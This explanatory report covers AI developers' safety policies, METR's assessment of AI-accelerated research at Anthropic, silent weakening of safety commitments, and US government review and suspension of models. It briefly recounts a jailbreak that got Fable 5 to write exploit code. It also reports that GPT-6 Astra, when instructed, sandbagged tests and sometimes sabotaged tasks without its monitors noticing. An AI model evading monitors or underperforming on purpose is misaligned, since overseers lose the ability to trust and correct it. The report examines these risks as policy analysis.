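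Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models. This extra approval is a good idea because every developer can use that argument at once.

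Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must not have a financial interest in the company.

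The problem with the first condition is that Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and if it decides that none has, nobody outside the company has to check. Since April, the Trust has been able to request a review anyway. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it did not request one for the August 2026 report.

### What critics object to

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz read version 3.0 of the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thought the policy amounted to trusting Anthropic, since the company can change the contents at any time and the standard is a "strong argument". He also accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

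Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a narrower objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Anthropic had given up its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Calvin also pointed out that its separate framework for legal compliance contains no binding provisions on internal use of models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as supporting California's SB 53, filtering biological content aggressively and delaying the release of its Mythos model.

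Amodei's list is good evidence of the company's character, but Calvin was asking what Anthropic had bound itself to do. Britain's reactor regulator did not need to know whether Westinghouse was conscientious, because nobody could build the nuclear island without final acceptance. Anthropic's old policy was similarly supposed to stop the company if safeguards were missing, but now the company goes ahead unless its leaders decide otherwise.

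Anthropic retained a few conditional promises to delay. One applies if it has developed, or is about to develop, a model above the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In that case, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It made a similar promise for the case in which all its relevant competitors can make such an argument. Anthropic admits that it will rarely know enough about its rivals to tell whether either condition is met.

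The critics' case is weaker because the old promises were hard to apply. A promise to stop at a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, and Anthropic had that problem with biology. It could have kept the promise and applied it whenever it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, as it did with Opus 4. But at the higher levels the required protections might not exist, and the company might have had to stop for a long time over a false alarm.

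### One threshold from August to November

Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the automated research threshold met if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, AI itself plausibly accounts for much of that doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

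Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that by August 2026, Claude led 26% of the AI research and development (R&D) work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, AI "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a brief instruction under human oversight. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic therefore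 did not consider the threshold met.

The report also covered Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. How much it improved on Mythos 5 depends on the measure. It was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

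Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the report than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central speed-up estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company wrote that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

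The difference between 1.97 and 2 affects whether the threshold is met but barely changes the danger. With the ninefold baseline used earlier to illustrate review intervals, a sixfold safety margin lasts 4.97 months at 1.97 and 4.89 months at 2, a difference of about two days.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published two documents on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR treats as an early warning.

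METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that number uncertain.

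The estimate could be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Infobae reports that METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Even if employees write code 12 times faster, they may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments.

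The documents differed partly because their authors could not have seen the same evidence:

| Published in 2026 | Conclusion | Latest evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August: Anthropic's Risk Report | AI speeds up research by less than a factor of two | Models in use on 15 July, including Model 2 |
| 5 November: METR's review of that report | The July models had plausibly crossed the threshold | Private version of the report and other internal data |
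| 5 November: METR's own assessment | Models are improving about twice as fast as before | Internal data up to October, including Models 3 and 4 |
| 10 November: Anthropic's amended prospectus | Threshold met | The overall rate of progress and what Anthropic expects from future models |

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Model 3 finished training in August–September and Model 4 in September–October, so Anthropic could not have counted them in its August report. They matter for the trend because an estimate without the newest internal models had come out at 1.7 instead of 1.9. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by the old pace.

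This excuses only part of the August report. METR based its calculation of 1.97 on figures that Anthropic already had. Hindsight may have helped METR with its broader judgement, which it made after seeing the later models. But Anthropic knew in August that it might have passed a factor of two, and its public readers did not.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on its expectations, as the policy allows. The policy already had this wording in August. Either Anthropic's expectations changed between August and November, or it did not apply that part of the test in August. METR's Ajeya Cotra had already concluded from her colleagues' assessment and the policy's text that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

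The case also shows how the burden of proof has moved. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. It brought in stronger protections for Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed one. Under version 3.4, the automated research threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is. In August 2026, a crossing was plausible, but Anthropic did not declare the threshold met.

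Anthropic could have treated the threshold as met in August, as a precaution, without having to withdraw a product. The policy pairs the threshold with better security research, detailed logs of all critical AI development, more alignment testing and stronger red-teaming. An outside review would also have become compulsory if the report was significantly redacted. To its credit, Anthropic had invited METR in anyway, but the public waited almost three months for METR's view.

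It is unclear what the November declaration means for the next Risk Report. The rule on outside review refers to a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic's declaration was about the overall pace of progress. The company could argue that no single model has crossed the threshold. That reading would defeat the rule's purpose, and Anthropic should say in advance that it won't adopt it.

### What redaction kept from readers

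METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power for experiments, and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) Readers of the public version learn that METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration in the next 12 months, but they can't check which possible obstacles it considered.

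METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose that the company had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than removing material without saying so. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Outside readers are especially useful when evidence is this ambiguous, but the redactions prevented them from examining it.

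Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

That is a serious argument for keeping training methods secret, but it does not apply to the August sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of two, from which competitors would have learned nothing about how to train a model. For each redaction, a reviewer could ask whether it hides a method or a conclusion, and insist that the developer publish the conclusions. Anthropic's policy already calls for outside reviewers to judge whether its redactions are reasonable.

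### Thresholds that change while the question is open

Anthropic changed the definition of the threshold while its models were approaching it. Version 3.0 described AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 added that the threshold would not be met if AI contributed a great deal but overall progress stayed constant or slowed, because the trend might then continue. That version took effect on 8 July, a week before the coverage date of the August report.

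There are reasonable arguments for each change. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, a runaway acceleration is less likely. Anthropic also admitted that the threshold had been difficult to put into practice. But a company that knows roughly where its models stand can't easily show that this knowledge didn't influence the new wording. Mowshowitz expects developers to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would allow such changes, but wants a much higher bar for them when a decision is pending.

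Developers also change deadlines. Anthropic's policy pairs its automated research threshold with ambitious security projects, whose first phase was due on 15 May 2026. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September to put the resources into broader security improvements. It published the change with its reasons, and the new priority may well have been the better one. The delay did not postpone the threshold, though, and the projects would be of limited use if they were finished after the danger they were meant to protect against had arrived.

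The company in the example could face the same temptation. Its closing test for cyberattacks requires that the model complete none of twenty attempted attacks. If the model completes one in week nine, an engineer might discover that the practice network had an unrealistic weakness and propose allowing two. Even if the engineer is right, the reviewers should report the result against the original test, explain the proposed change, and keep the model's command-line access off until someone without a stake in the release agrees to the change.

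### How much changes without notice

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers tell readers about changes like these. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with each company's own account of its revisions. Seven of the twelve had published at least two versions. Across twelve pairs of successive versions from these seven companies, Zhu traced 710 commitments, defined as any statement that commits the developer to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

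Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For instance, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once gave twice the 2020–2024 rates as an example of acceleration. A later version dropped that figure and referred only to acceleration from historical rates, although the company announced that it had sharpened its capability levels.

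The eight pairs for which the company had published an account contained 392 material changes. Of these, 252 (64%) were silent by the strict measure and 118 (30%) by the lenient measure, under which a vague reference to the type of commitment is enough. Anthropic's move to version 3.0 involved 86 material changes, of which 58 were silent by the strict measure and 27 by the lenient one. Anthropic never identified the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

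More worryingly, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. About 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since the people who write these accounts may be more interested in what is new.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Changes that made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another counted as weakenings, but excluding them only lowers the share to 70%. The silence figures leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit.

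AI did most of the coding, and the checks on it were only partly independent. A Claude model made the first pass over all 710 commitments. Zhu then decided 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Later, Claude models repeated the coding three times. Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments where any run disagreed with the earlier decisions, and had fresh Claude models code them again without seeing the earlier answers.

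Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. They agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but less well on whether a company had announced a change fully, partly or not at all. Their agreement scores on announcement were 0.59 and 0.60, below the customary minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were between full and partial announcement, which affects the strict measure but not the lenient one. The strict rate for the sample was 52% or 55% with the other models' coding and 58% with Zhu's.

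Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, and also wrote the rules and held the hypothesis. All the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, and similar models may make the same mistakes. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The main finding is more reliable because Zhu published the coding with the original passages, so readers can check any commitment against the text.

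Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A redline makes such a list possible but leaves some of the work to the reader. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the markings showed all five material changes but left the direction of two unclear.

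## Government review before release and suspension afterwards

METR could examine Anthropic's data only because Anthropic invited it. The US government became involved in decisions about new models in June 2026, when it set up a voluntary review of the most capable ones before release. Ten days later, it used export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to restrict two models already on the market.

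### The procedure in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how able a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
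2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The developer can then release the model to everyone else when it likes. Under the order, this section cannot be read as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, and an even earlier one would have made vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

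Letting trusted partners use a model first can be a good compensating measure. If the model is good at finding software flaws, a hospital that gets it a few weeks before attackers do can repair its own systems. But the order sets no length for this stage and no condition for ending it. It also doesn't specify what happens if the government finds something alarming on day 25, so the company in the example could learn that its model had broken into a classified test network and still put it on sale the following week.

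The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not address the company's question about biological-weapons filters. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

### When a reviewed model changes

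The order has no rule for reviewing a model again after an update. A developer could submit the update as a new model under development, but it doesn't have to. If the developer only gave the model a command line or a better scaffold, there would be no new model to submit, even though the system might have become much better at cyberattacks.

No rule published by late 2026 appears to specify when a changed model must be reviewed again. The government has kept the detailed framework confidential, so it may contain such a rule, but press accounts of its contents don't mention one. Earlier agreements let the National Institute of Standards and Technology test Anthropic's and OpenAI's major new models before and after release, but didn't require a new review when a model changed. Anthropic promised in June to give the government early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas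 relevant to national security, though Anthropic would presumably judge which updates do. The bill introduced in Congress in November would require a review of substantially modified versions, but it is not law.

A full review of every update would be slow. At 30 days each, reviewing the five updates GPT-4o received in its first year would have taken 150 days in total. The government could instead rerun its benchmark on each update, with current tools and scaffolds, and fully review only versions that score clearly higher than the last one it fully reviewed.

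### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, it ordered Anthropic on 12 June to immediately cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

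In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also wrote that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and others had spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. This testing did not protect the company from a suspension three days after release.

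On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

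A block rate of 99% may sound better than it is. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

However, Anthropic wrote that the few answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker, and a hundred blocked requests from one account should attract attention.

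Anthropic's best argument against the suspension was that it removed little danger. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This is the R₁ − R₀ argument from the safety case described earlier, here based on a direct comparison. But Anthropic chose and ran that comparison, and the government has not published its own evidence. Officials also couldn't be sure on the first day that the technique would expose only minor abilities, since Fable 5 shared its weights with a model that Anthropic considered too capable at hacking for general release. A pause of a few days to find out would have been easy to defend, but a 19-day suspension without a public statement of what Anthropic had to fix is harder to defend.

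Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since started drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic proposes scoring a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. A government could use such a scale to decide in advance which findings justify a suspension. The government should check the scores independently, because the companies drafting the scale would gain from a lenient one.

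### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still under restriction, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. According to TechCentral, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

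The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that tests new models, then ran further tests. OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions and released the model to the public on 9 July. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a source said the administration had given OpenAI permission, but a White House official denied it: "No such permission is required or granted."

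The official was right about the executive order, which gives the government no power to refuse a release. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two models overnight under a different law, so a White House request was hard to turn down. If the government approved the release informally, outsiders can't tell which questions it answered or who is responsible for any it left open.

### The confidential framework and GPT-6 Astra

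The government finished its framework by early August and showed it to selected companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either term. Developers must store a submitted model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of who uses it, and limit their own employees' access during the review.

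Limiting employees' access matters because companies often use a new model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that many proposals for regulation have missed this internal use. But officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The reviewers then test nearly the same system that customers will get, which avoids the problem of a last-minute update. By then, though, employees may already have used the model for months, and there is little time to fix what the reviewers find. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) makes the related criticism that restrictions just before release don't slow the development of more capable models.

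OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, which it had found to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, for government review and began a phased release on 3 September. Altman called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch describes the company's own tests and safeguards but does not mention the government's review. Neither OpenAI nor the government has to publish the review's results.

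OpenAI's overview leaves open whether its monitors can reliably catch Astra misbehaving. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI is still investigating. Meanwhile, it monitors all customers' use of Astra with tools, but this safeguard partly depends on the monitors' ability to detect such behavior. OpenAI says Astra did these things mostly when instructed to, and was less likely than the previous model to break safety rules in other tests. That reduces the risk, but the question still needs a test that would settle it and a date for doing so.

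### Which parts of an interim approval were present

All three cases involved some form of staged release, but the public record lacks much of what would make them interim approvals.

| Part | GPT-5.6 preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the order | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted users | Small group of partners known to the government | Nobody at first, then some US organisations for Mythos 5 | Users admitted in phases |
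| Deferred items | None published | The reported way past Fable 5's safeguards | OpenAI names one, on evading monitors |
| Closing test | None published | None published in advance | None published |
| Expiry | "In the coming weeks" | No date | None published |

Permitted users are the only part that every case specified in some form, perhaps because a developer can't release a model in stages without deciding who gets access first. But a list of users limits the risk only if there is reason to trust the people on it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in August and found no published criteria for choosing them.

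The Fable 5 case came closest to a deferred item that was properly closed. The fault was known, Anthropic built a fix, and CAISI tested the safeguards before and after. But the case had no pass mark set beforehand. If Anthropic had blocked the technique in only 95% of cases, nobody outside the talks could have predicted whether the models would return.

The GPT-5.6 preview may have had a private list of questions. Without one, it was closer to a pilot or a simple delay. The difference would have mattered if a customer had found a serious fault in August, because the government and OpenAI would have needed to know whether their earlier tests had covered it.

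### What Britain's testers could and could not do

Britain's AISI tests models for their developers and has no power to block a release, but its work can still be very useful. In May 2026 it tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, about a month after the model's first launch. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the new version completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The executive order does not require a retest of this kind. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, but even one success shows that the model can complete the attack.

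AISI can also test for things a cyber benchmark doesn't measure. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on the institute's tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it. Developers can use such findings to fix faults before launch, and customers can use them to decide whether and how to use the model. But a developer that disagrees with AISI can release the model anyway, or choose not to submit its next model for testing.

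AISI's access became less certain in September. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI did test Astra, which came out two days later. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

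On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again get models before release. When a reporter asked how long this would last, he was confident about the latest generation of models but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

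Testing models after Washington does need not do much harm if AISI still has time before the launch. But if developers submit models to Washington as late as possible, AISI may get only a few days, or none. It therefore needs a minimum testing period as well as a promise of access. AISI could also ask to test updates after release, without a launch deadline, though customers would already be using them.

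### The dispute over secrecy

De Mooy accepts that reviewing models with strong cyber abilities before release is reasonable, but she objects to a process that depends on officials' discretion. She wants the government to publish which kinds of ability trigger a review, so that a developer can predict before a training run ends whether its model will need one. She also wants a maximum length for reviews, written reasons, a right of appeal and annual statistics. Each review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law.

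She cites export control as a precedent. For decades the US government published the key lengths at which encryption came under its rules but kept its assessment methods secret. The analogy is imperfect because anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, whereas a model's score depends on how testers elicit its capabilities. The government could still publish a rough criterion, such as the ability to break into a defended network without human help, and keep the exact tasks classified.

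Others complain about unequal access to the rules, because the large companies at the August meeting know what the framework contains and most smaller ones don't. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish it. Fortune found that developers of open models worried customers would prefer closed products that appeared to have government approval. Favouritism is also a risk. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Published criteria would make it easier to show that such a dispute had not influenced a later review.

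There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed cyber benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the NSA considers feasible, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on published tasks. Semafor adds that the science of evaluation is young, so the government may not have much to hide. In its account, the review mainly gives officials a head start on new attacks and defences, which they would want to keep private anyway. A White House official gave a weaker reason in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that the government need not broadcast something just because it is unclassified.

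Secrecy about the tests is easier to justify than secrecy about the procedure. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that a review took 24 days and ended with conditions. If the science is young, outside researchers could help improve the methods that aren't sensitive. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

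De Mooy's proposed time limit is more debatable. If the government hasn't finished its review when time runs out, she would let the developer release the model unless officials invoke a legal power to stop it. That would prevent indefinite delays, but it would also reward a developer for answering questions slowly. For the company in the example, a better default would be to allow release without the command line. That would keep government inaction from blocking the whole product, without letting the company get the dangerous configuration by waiting.

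### What a suspension can undo

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 quickly because the model ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Customers sent requests and received answers but never had the weights. A developer that hosts its model can also withdraw part of it, by switching off a tool, blocking a subject or restoring an earlier version, and the change reaches every customer at once.

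Users keep what a model produced before it was suspended. Someone who had used Fable 5 to find a flaw in a company's network on 10 June would still have known about it on 13 June. Anthropic kept customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it could investigate ways around the safeguards. A developer with such records can look for earlier misuse and warn the likely victims.

Suspension also harms people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among security and technology companies, some of which wanted such models to find and fix software flaws. If attackers could get similar help from other models, as Anthropic's tests suggested, the suspension may have hurt defenders more than attackers. Customers could still use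 Anthropic's older models, but a hospital that had built a system around Fable 5 would have needed to test a replacement before trusting it.

These costs make officials and companies reluctant to suspend a model. The long dispute over the drug Makena showed a similar reluctance. A company can lower the costs by keeping an older version ready, telling customers in advance what could lead to a suspension, and making sure it can cut off some users without cutting off all of them. The company in the example knows which two hundred businesses it serves, but to comply with an order like the one of 12 June, it would also need to know the nationality of each employee who used the model.

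Neither review nor suspension works once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, copy it and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they use it. The developer can delete the original file, and a government can forbid further distribution, but neither can retrieve the copies. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at certain chokepoints.

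Review before publication therefore matters most for open models, but the US framework excludes them. The exclusion is partly realistic, because the US government can't expect Chinese developers to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese developers' models (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). But American developers publish weights too. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

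An interim approval makes little sense for published weights, because most compensating measures only work while the company hosts the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove filters, ignore identity checks, and give the model a command line in an afternoon. Before publication, reviewers would have to test the model without its safeguards and with the best tools available, and resolve every open issue that could lead to serious harm. If the company in the example wanted to publish its weights, it could sell the hosted version first, finish both deferred tests on it, and use the results to decide whether to publish.
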